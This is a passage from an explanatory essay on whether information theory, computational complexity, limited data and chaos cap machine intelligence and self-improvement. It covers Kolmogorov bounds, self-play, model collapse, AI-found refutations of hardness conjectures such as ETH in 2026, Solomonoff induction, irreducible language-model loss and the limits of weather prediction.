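The arguments from information theory start from a machine with no outside help. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which agents get no advice and face no external test. They have to work out for themselves how to improve. He went on to argue that the Kolmogorov complexity of such a program can grow only logarithmically:

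K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + log₂ n + c, approximately

- P₀ is the original program.
- Pₙ is the version that exists after n rounds of self-improvement.
- K is Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length in bits.
- c is a fixed number of bits.

The bound holds because anyone can reproduce version n from the original program, the number n and a short instruction to run the process for n rounds. Specifying a million takes about 20 bits, so apart from the instruction, whose length is fixed, a million rounds add less information than three letters of ordinary text. A reply in the mailing-list thread *A model of RSI* went further and called self-rewriting "only an illusion", because you can always describe a program that changes itself as a fixed program with changing data.

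The bound would limit intelligence only if intelligence required Kolmogorov complexity. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* objects that random noise has the highest complexity, while a very small program can generate an entire universe. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a Twitter user who argued from complexity that self-improvement is impossible. A commenter on that post reduces the argument to the claim that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate. That may be true given unlimited time, but the new machine can run much faster than the simulation.

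Complexity matters somewhat, because Legg's theorem implies that a sealed machine can barely extend the range of sequences it can learn to predict. But in practice speed limits machines more, and a machine could rewrite itself to run a million times faster while adding almost nothing to its complexity.

### Self-play

Game-playing programs show how much a machine can gain within Mahoney's bound. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules and games against itself. It began with random moves, and within a day it was stronger than the best existing programs.

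Given a position, AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to examine hundreds of possible continuations and finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network to imitate the results of the search and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

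The trained network contains millions of numbers but has very little Kolmogorov complexity, because in principle anyone with the training program, the rules and the random-number generator's seed could repeat the training and get the same network. AlphaZero therefore went from random play to superhuman play with almost no increase in complexity. The rules already determined which moves were best, and through computation AlphaZero gained the ability to find good moves quickly.

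*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. Processing cannot create information about the world that the data did not contain, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality. But a finite machine rarely extracts everything its data contains. In one of the paper's experiments, programs saw 16 binary digits produced by a hidden rule and had to predict the next 64. Predictions improved as a program searched through longer possible rules, although the data stayed the same. In the widest search, averaging over all the rules that fit the data gave 75% accuracy. A small neural network trained on the same 16 digits got 54%, only slightly better than guessing.

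### Training on one's own output

Zenil and colleagues are skeptical of a different process, in which a model generates text and its successor learns to imitate that text. The standard training method penalizes the successor for giving a low probability to what it sees. Its average penalty is:

loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

- Q is the set of probabilities that the old model gives to possible outputs, and R is the successor's.
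- H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is. The successor can't change it.
- D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the old model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical.

The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. In practice, the successor may be worse, because it learns from a finite sample that can miss rare outputs. In a simple model where each generation copies the output frequencies in N samples from the last, the chance that two random outputs differ shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, that chance falls by about 63% over 1,000 generations. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

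A small amount of outside data can prevent it. Suppose real data makes up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. By the 99th update, the share of real data has fallen to 1% and, if sampling errors are negligible, only 1% of the original error remains. But the share must not fall too fast. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error would never fall below half its original size.

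Outside correction can take forms other than training data. Zenil and colleagues gave three systems the first eight digits produced by each of 48 hidden rules, then let them add one digit of evidence in each of 14 rounds. One system accepted its own predictions as evidence, another learned the true digits at random positions, and the third learned the true digits at the positions where it was most uncertain.

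| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on later digits | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own predictions | 54% | 1 of 48 |
| True digits at random positions | 99% | 42 of 48 |
| True digits where the system was most uncertain | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three systems stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, even the one that was learning nothing, so a consistency check would not have exposed it. The rules were simple and the systems tiny, but the experiment isolates the assumption that matters, that something outside the system can show it is wrong.

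Real AI development includes many such corrections. The rules of the game determined who won each of AlphaZero's games, whatever its network had predicted. However confident a model is, a proof checker will reject its invalid proofs, and its programs can fail their tests. Genewein and colleagues expect that training on data a system generates by interacting with simulations and the real world could relieve a shortage of human data. They also think it plausible that models already help create better training data for their successors by reasoning at length before they answer. If developers keep only the answers that pass a check, the successor trains on data that is better than the old model's typical output.

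Zenil and colleagues say in their title that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but they do not claim that self-improvement is impossible. They define symbolic model synthesis as building explicit models, such as programs or equations, and testing them, and they include neural networks that do this. They also say that Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra already do it to some extent, so their negative result applies to hardly any leading system.

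### When the test also has to improve

Zenil and colleagues identify a harder problem for broad self-improvement. The rules of chess never change, but an AI that becomes better at science or at designing AI may also need better tests. If it writes those tests itself, it might improve its scores without improving anything else. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by using fixed programming problems, but its design relies on the assumption that systems that are better at solving them are also better at improving themselves.

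A designer doesn't need to match its successor's intelligence to test it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A computer that could never find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can check a proposed pair with one multiplication. If a new system finds such factors and the old one couldn't, that is good evidence that the new system is better at this task. Proofs, faster programs and designs that engineers can build and measure can be checked in the same way. Feedback is much weaker for questions such as whether an economic policy will turn out well in 30 years, where even a correct answer may be impossible to recognize in time.

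## Does computational complexity put a ceiling on intelligence?

Some problems have answers that are easy to check but seem very hard to find. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, tries to establish which of them are in fact hard. Programs can solve every problem in this section, unlike the undecidable ones, but might need longer than the age of the universe. Some skeptics expect machine intelligence to stall at such problems. Their case relies largely on conjectures about how hard the problems are, and AI models refuted several of the best-known conjectures in October 2026.

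### What exponential cost means

Suppose you are choosing wedding guests from n candidates, and your family has set many conditions. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or invite Carol". 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list meets every condition. You can check a proposed list in minutes, but the obvious way to find one that works is to try all 2^n lists.

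Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The same is true of thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and route planning.

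Faster computers barely help with a problem that takes 2^n steps. The table uses the computing speeds from the section on physics and counts each operation as one step.

| Computer | Steps available | Largest n at a cost of 2^n | Largest n at a cost of n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI chip for a year | 8 × 10^21 | 72 | 20 million |
| 1,000 chips for a year | 8 × 10^24 | 82 | 200 million |
| Gigawatt data center for a year | 8 × 10^27 | 92 | 2 billion |
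| The same data center at the Landauer limit | 6 × 10^35 | 118 | 860 billion |
| The universe since it began | 10^120 | 398 | 10^40 |

When the number of steps doubles with each guest, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more guests in the same time, because 2^10 is about 1,000. It could handle ten times as many guests if the number of steps grew as n³, where n is the number of guests.

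Better algorithms help more. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the consultant John D. Cook (2026) explains that an algorithm from 1985 solves 3-SAT in about 1.618^n steps. Later algorithms need about 1.31^n steps, which would let the data center handle around 240 guests instead of 92. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, and a few hundred more guests would be too many for any computer that had to search for a solution under the hardest possible combination of conditions.

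### Walsh's argument

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh used this kind of growth to argue against a technological singularity. He argues that the exponential improvement in computers that proponents often cite is not enough to overcome computational complexity. If a problem with n items takes 2^n steps and computers double in speed every year, the largest problem they can solve in a given time grows by only one item a year. For some problems, the number of steps rises even faster. Trying every order of 20 items takes 20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1 steps, and adding a 21st item multiplies that by 21, which takes more than four years of doubling to offset.

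Quantum computers would not remove the problem. The general quantum method for searching 2^n possibilities takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so it only doubles the largest n that a computer can handle in a given number of steps.

Walsh is right that some problems will be too hard for any superintelligence, but they are too hard for people too, usually on much smaller instances. To argue that exponential growth in the computation required puts a meaningful ceiling on intelligence, a skeptic would have to show that the tasks on which a superintelligence would need to outdo people are among these hard problems, and that solving them slightly better would gain it little.

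In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen disputes both steps of this argument. One objection is that complexity theory mostly supplies worst-case bounds, which apply to the hardest instances of a problem and are a poor guide to typical ones. Engineers routinely use 3-SAT programs to look for faults in chip designs, with formulas that can have over a million variables. The programs usually succeed because formulas that describe real chips are full of regularities, but they would fail on some formulas with only a few hundred variables that were designed to be difficult.

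Another objection is that an approximate answer is often good enough. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, and its yes-or-no version is NP-complete. Even so, the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun has found a tour of 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest one. A superintelligence could shorten this tour by no more than 0.05%, because the tour is already nearly optimal rather than because the problem is too hard.

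Walsh anticipated both objections. He grants that AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, but says there are fundamental limits on how good these can be. Some theorems support this. If every condition names three different people, a random guest list meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than that, even when a perfect list exists. But this is another worst-case bound, and heuristics do far better than seven-eighths on most formulas that people need to solve.

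Branwen also argues that small advantages can have large consequences, especially when they accumulate. Suppose two players have 100 coins each and bet one coin at a time until one of them is broke. A player with a 51% chance of winning each bet wins all the coins 98% of the time. Exponential growth in the computation required might keep a machine's lead on each task small, as Walsh's argument suggests, but the machine could still win nearly every long contest.

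### Chess and the time hierarchy theorem

Chess is a good test of what a limit on computation implies, because its limit is proven rather than conjectured. Ordinary chess has a fixed board size, so to study how computation time grows, theorists use a generalized version on an n × n board with more pieces. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in this version takes exponential time. No future algorithm can change that, whether or not P = NP. Yet chess engines beat every human on the ordinary board, because winning only requires playing better than the opponent.

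Their result builds on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It states that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's Saboteur argument. Suppose we want to know whether a program of length n, given its own code as input, answers yes within 2^n steps. A computer can find out by running the program for that long. If another program could always predict the answer much faster, a saboteur could run the prediction on its own code and give the opposite answer before the time was up, so no such program exists.

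Some problems need exponential time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to translate any problem a computer can solve in exponential time into a position on a large enough chessboard, so generalized chess is as hard as any of these problems.

Theorists have few proofs like this for problems that people need to solve. For 3-SAT and the traveling salesman problem, they rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved conjectures that no algorithm can beat some stated rate. They have also proved many theorems about what follows if these assumptions are true.

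### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that creating human-like intelligence by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She must find a program of limited length that picks an appropriate behavior in new situations slightly more often than chance would.

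The proof links the engineer's task to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be as hard as anything in NP. The solver of that problem gets examples from a source and must decide whether a short program fits the source perfectly or no program up to a somewhat greater length does better than chance. An engineer with a fast method for her own task could solve Hirahara's problem by running the method on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a short program must fit the source. So a fast method for the engineer's task would give fast randomized algorithms for all of NP, which nearly all experts think impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI may be possible in principle but that nobody will make it this way in practice.

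Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. Hirahara's result concerns a method that must work for every possible source, including sources designed to hide their pattern, whereas human behavior is one particular source. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behavior is as hard to learn as the worst sources. They would also have to account for the inductive biases of any real learning system, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others and may happen to suit the data.

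Guerzhoy's criticism seems decisive. Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so one could replace human behavior with labels on photographs and "prove" that machines cannot learn to recognize cats. The use of the no free lunch theorem against general intelligence involves a similar mistake, since it also treats the real world as an arbitrary one. Language models already predict what people will write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only a small part of human behavior, but their theorem gives no reason why the rest should be harder to predict.

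### The refutations of October 2026

Around 2024, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch drafted a blog post on why he believed three famous hardness assumptions. AI models had refuted all three by the time he published it on November 1, 2026, as part of Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

Two of the assumptions concern problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest distance between every two places on a map of n places, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades researchers had found only improvements too small to lower the exponents of 2 and 3. The assumptions were that nobody could lower these exponents at all.

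*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Claude discovered the central method, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The method multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are wanted. A recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes all the entries, and Claude's version skips every branch of the recursion that is used only to compute unwanted entries. Theorists already knew how to turn both 3SUM and shortest paths into this kind of multiplication problem.

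Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches using other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked dates from 1981. So the assumptions had survived because no one had combined the right published ideas, not because of any known barrier.

The third assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It says that there is some number c greater than 0 for which every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas. Better algorithms could then reduce c, but never below some fixed value. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, and Anthropic posted its own the next day. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time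 Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, leaving out a factor that hardly matters:

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)), for some constant C

As n grows, the fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. Both companies' algorithms can also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

People soon found simpler proofs. By late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an 18-page paper they describe as "elementary and self-contained". Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalize them.

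| Problem | Assumed minimum | New running time | Where the gain begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | About n² | n^1.9992 | Twice as fast at 2^1,250 numbers, if constant factors are equal |
| All-pairs shortest paths | About n³ | n^2.9995 | Twice as fast at 2^2,000 places, if constant factors are equal |
| 3-SAT | 2^(cn) for some c > 0 | 2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)) | Beats the best older algorithms beyond an estimated 2^(8.6 billion) variables |

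Other conjectured limits were disproved along with them. The Cluster Editing problem is to change at most k links between items so that they form groups in which every item is linked to all the others in its group and to none outside it. Researchers had conjectured that some algorithm solves it in time less than exponential in k, and others had shown that this was false if ETH was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves the original conjecture. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another standard assumption.

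### Why computers did not get faster

The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithms in the table to run faster than older ones. The running-time formula for 3-SAT shows part of the reason. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still be about 0.97n for an input with a million variables. The best older algorithms have an exponent of about 0.39n, which the new one would not match until n reached around 2^560.

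The real crossover point is much higher. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, puts it at about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables for Anthropic's algorithm as published, and lowers it to an estimated 2^(8.6 billion) with improvements. The algorithm splits the problem into groups that share information and then works in levels. Each level squares the number of groups and reduces the exponent by about 30%. The algorithm beats the older ones on general formulas only when the exponent falls to about a ten-thousandth of its brute-force value, which takes around 27 levels. Squaring even the number 2 that many times gives 2^134,217,728. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes this one could beat the older ones below about 2^6,000 variables, so fine-tuning will not make it practical.

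OpenAI's algorithm does nothing new on inputs of realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses.

Many other hard problems gain nothing even in theory. *Computational Complexity* notes that translating the traveling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the improvement disappears. The best algorithms for the traveling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds a similar obstacle for several problems whose solution must form a connected network.

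Faster algorithms for 3SUM may become practical sooner. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constant factors in theirs enormous, but within weeks others had found simpler methods and lower exponents. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in about n^1.965 time and mentions an AI-generated one at n^1.921. If the other factors were equal, the first would take half as long as the textbook n^2 method at about 400 million numbers, and the second at about 6,500. But the textbook method is very simple and the other factors differ, so it probably remains the better choice for now.

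The limit ETH placed on solving 3-SAT never held engineers back. ETH concerned the hardest formulas as their size grows without bound, while the programs that check chip designs depend on typical formulas of ordinary size. Those programs already worked when people believed ETH, and its refutation hasn't improved them.

### How much conjectured limits are worth

Gasarch's first reason for believing each assumption was that many people had tried and failed to find a better algorithm, though he noted that this was not mathematical evidence. It is especially weak support for a ceiling on intelligence, because the failures may reflect human limits as much as the difficulty of the problem. A skeptic who concludes that no intelligence could succeed is assuming that people are already close to the best possible problem-solvers, which is what the skeptic needs to prove.

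The case for P ≠ NP is stronger. Gasarch also argues that because 3-SAT is NP-complete, a fast algorithm for it would make every problem in NP easy, including thousands that people in different fields have attacked separately. He regretted that there is no similar theorem for 3SUM.

The refutations also changed less than they might seem to. Most results based on ETH survive with slightly smaller exponents if one switches to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026). They make this point in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, in reply to a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not come close to violating it. For example, under ETH,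 finding a route that visits every junction of a flat road map exactly once needed an exponent of about √n. Under SH, the exponent still cannot be any fixed power of n below one-half. Brunner and colleagues also list still weaker assumptions in case SH fails too.

AI has also confirmed some limits. A fourth assumption that Gasarch had favored, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. It implies that, unless P = NP, fast algorithms cannot guarantee more than a certain quality of approximation on many problems, which supports part of Walsh's case. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another conjectured limit, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers have considered a warm-up for that problem since the 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions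 and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any n × n table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of n.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. A proof that P = NP could matter enormously if it came with a practical algorithm, because finding a short proof or a good design would then be about as easy as checking one. As the 3-SAT results illustrate, though, the algorithm might be one that nobody could ever use. A proof that P ≠ NP would turn the most widely believed hardness assumption into a proven limit, as firm as the one on generalized chess. Because that limit would be a worst-case bound, it would leave open how much better than people a machine could do on the instances that come up in practice.

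## How much can intelligence achieve with limited data in an unpredictable world?

A 3-SAT formula contains all the information needed to solve it, and only the computing is hard. Questions about the world often depend on information the reasoner doesn't have. A doctor may lack the one test result that would distinguish two diseases, and thinking harder will not supply it. Information theory limits how much any reasoner can infer from the data it has, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Both limits would apply to a superintelligence, but they would constrain it much more in some fields than in others.

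### How much evidence it takes

Suppose one of a million hypotheses is true and no evidence yet favors any of them. On average, the answer to a yes-or-no question rules out at most half of them. Nineteen reliable answers are not enough to find the true hypothesis, but twenty are, because they can distinguish 2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities.

Most evidence is less clear-cut and only makes some hypotheses more likely than others. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky imagines a box that always beeps for the winning lottery combination but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. A beep multiplies the odds that a combination is the winner by four. Evidence that doubles the odds provides one bit, so each beep provides two. The table shows the same test applied to one of the million hypotheses, using several independent boxes.

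| Boxes that beep | Bits of evidence | Odds that the hypothesis is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20 | About even | 51% |
| 14 | 28 | 268 to 1 | 99.6% |

A wrong hypothesis has only about a one-in-a-million chance of making all ten boxes beep, but with 999,999 wrong hypotheses, about one will pass on average. A more intelligent reasoner who has only the same ten beeps has no grounds for more confidence.

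A more intelligent reasoner can ask better questions, though. Someone who asks about the million hypotheses one at a time would gain 20 bits from a "yes" to the first question, but the chance of that is one in a million, so the question yields only about 0.00002 bits on average. Finding the answer this way takes about 500,000 questions on average. A question that splits the remaining possibilities in half yields a full bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide on average, so 20 such questions are enough.

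### The best possible learner

Solomonoff induction, the incomputable method of prediction built into AIXI, shows how little data an ideal learner would need. It starts with every computable hypothesis and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length. Suppose it has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s that a program of K bits produces without any randomness. A short argument limits its mistakes:

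1. The true program starts with a weight of at least 2^(−K), and all the weights together add up to at most 1.
2. The learner always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. If it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on hypotheses that the new digit refutes.
3. After m mistakes, at most 2^(−m) of the weight is left. The true program is never refuted, so at least 2^(−K) is left. Therefore m is at most K.

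If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the learner will therefore make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the sequence goes on forever. No other learner can do much better in every case. For any string of 1,000 digits, there is a program of little more than 1,000 bits that prints it, so for any learner, some program of that length prints a sequence that makes each of the learner's first 1,000 guesses wrong.

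Many processes are partly random, and for these Ray Solomonoff proved a more general bound in 1978:

expected total of (Mₜ − μₜ)² over all predictions ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 + c

- μₜ is the true probability that digit t will be a 1, given the digits before it.
- Mₜ is the probability that Solomonoff induction gives.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities.
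- c is a fixed number.

For a 1,000-bit process, the total squared error is at most about 693 plus c. Because this total stays finite over an endless series of predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the learner's probabilities converge on the true ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that this holds for data from any computable process, but that the bound doesn't determine how accurate any particular prediction will be. A sequence could follow a simple pattern for a trillion digits and then break it in a way the learner didn't expect.

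Even after its predictions converge, the learner still makes mistakes when events are random. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the learner soon estimates the chance of heads at nearly 70%, but it still gets about 30% of the flips wrong, as would someone who had known the bias all along. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives an upper bound on how many more mistakes the learner makes than a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The mistakes it makes from ignorance therefore become rarer as it sees more data, while randomness continues to cause others indefinitely.

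The bound leaves a lot of room for better learners. Ten thousand bits is about half a page of text. If a process follows a rule that short, an ideal learner would need at most 10,000 surprises to learn it, however much data people have needed to work out similar rules. But this ideal learner has unlimited computing power. A real machine cannot search through all the possible rules, so it could do much worse with the same data.

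### What language models cannot predict

Language models have a measurable version of the same limit. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

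loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Bigger models and more data shrink the last two terms, but the first term, the irreducible loss, stays the same. For the researchers' own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. An infinitely large model with infinite data would still have about 87% of that loss. On average, it would be as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

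*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that this term is the loss of an ideal predictor, which assigns every possible next token its true probability. That loss comes only from the unpredictability of the text itself.

Nobody has an ideal predictor, so researchers extrapolate from real ones, and their estimates vary. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, extrapolate from the losses of publicly released models of different sizes. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits a curve to how several models' losses fall as they see more context. The table gives the results in bits per character (the first two rows are strictly in bits per byte, which is nearly the same for English).

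| Source | Text | Estimated irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Educational web pages, 512 bytes of context | 0.59 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages from summer 2026, up to 1,024 tokens of context | 0.46 (range 0.38 to 0.48) |
| *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* | General web pages | 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model |
| *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* | Wikipedia | 0.69 |
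| *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* | Poetry | 1.20 |

The irreducible loss for the same web pages should not depend on the model used. The estimates range from 0.71 to 0.84, which suggests that they partly reflect the models' weaknesses.

The choice of formula matters even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same set of training runs on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave an irreducible loss of 0.22, and a newer one called Farseer gave less than a millionth. The paper defends the lower figure on the grounds that a passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a training set, so only one token follows it there. This shows that a model could memorize the training set, but not that anyone could predict the next token of a new program.

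The irreducible loss also depends on what information the predictor has. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that the unpredictability of the next token falls as a power law in the length of the preceding text. Other kinds of information would reduce it too. For example, a predictor can't work out a stranger's phone number from the words "my number is", however intelligent it is, but it might be able to if it also had a phone book.

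A model that reached the irreducible loss could be far more intelligent than any person. Suppose a web page gives the product of two 300-digit primes and then lists the primes, smaller one first. No existing model could predict the primes' digits, but the product determines them, so an ideal predictor would get every digit right and they add nothing to the irreducible loss.

Small differences in loss can also represent a lot of knowledge. On the educational web pages, the best model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, only 0.044 above their estimate of the minimum. Over a book of 500,000 characters, that gap adds up to about 22,000 bits. Picking one hypothesis out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the gap is equivalent to about 1,100 such choices.

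### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast based on slightly inaccurate measurements eventually becomes useless. The time this takes is roughly:

t ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

The tolerance is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, which might be 5°C for a temperature forecast. The rate at which errors grow is λ. If errors double every day, as they do in some weather models, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day.

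| Initial error | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 5.6 days |
| 0.0001°C | 15.6 days |
| 0.0000001°C | 25.6 days |

Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, because the error doubles each day and 2^10 is about 1,000. A forecast for a year ahead would require measurements about 10^108 times more accurate than those in the first row. Problems that take 2^n steps are similar, in that a huge increase in resources makes only slightly larger problems solvable.

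In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts might have a time limit that better measurements cannot remove, although the formula implies no such limit. Errors grow faster in small features such as gusts than in large ones such as storms. Better instruments confine the error to smaller features, where it grows back faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less.

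To see how this could produce a fixed horizon, suppose errors in medium-sized weather systems take five days to spoil the forecast for systems twice as large. In a standard theory of turbulence, this process takes 63% as long each time the size is halved. The delays are then 5 days, 3.1 days, 2 days and so on, and they add up to only 13.5 days even if the series never ends.

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes. In more realistic simulations, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

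Vonich and Hakim tested the limit of weather prediction with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast for a past date, compared it with the weather that followed, and traced the errors back through the neural network to find small changes to the starting conditions that would make the forecast more accurate. They did this repeatedly for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state, yet they cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of 61 cases that they adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33 days.

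This method works only when the later weather is already known, so it cannot produce real forecasts. It also partly corrects GraphCast's own flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors always ruined forecasts within two weeks, no starting conditions could have produced a forecast that matched the real atmosphere for a month. They suspect that errors in gusts and clouds have only a weak effect on large weather systems. But GraphCast, the weather model they used, is chaotic, and its errors double about once a day. Over 30 days, a tiny change to the starting conditions can grow a billionfold, so someone who knows the outcome can use such changes to steer the forecast towards it. Longer forecasts required finer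 adjustments, and they had to double the numerical precision to get past two weeks. The experiment casts some doubt on a fixed two-week limit, but an intelligent forecaster would still need measurements that nobody knows how to make.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine would add to output. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), who heads Anthropic, proposes asking how much extra intelligence would add. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project may likewise lack something other than intelligence. The limiting factors he lists are missing data, chaos, laws and social constraints, physical limits and the speed of the outside world. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting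 a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Experiments that run in real time set a particularly clear limit on how quickly intelligence can produce results. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight one-year experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A team that thinks a thousand times faster still needs just over eight years. If it also designs better experiments, so that it needs only three instead of eight, development takes just over three years. Further increases in thinking speed would save almost no time, but better judgment about what to test could still reduce the number of experiments.

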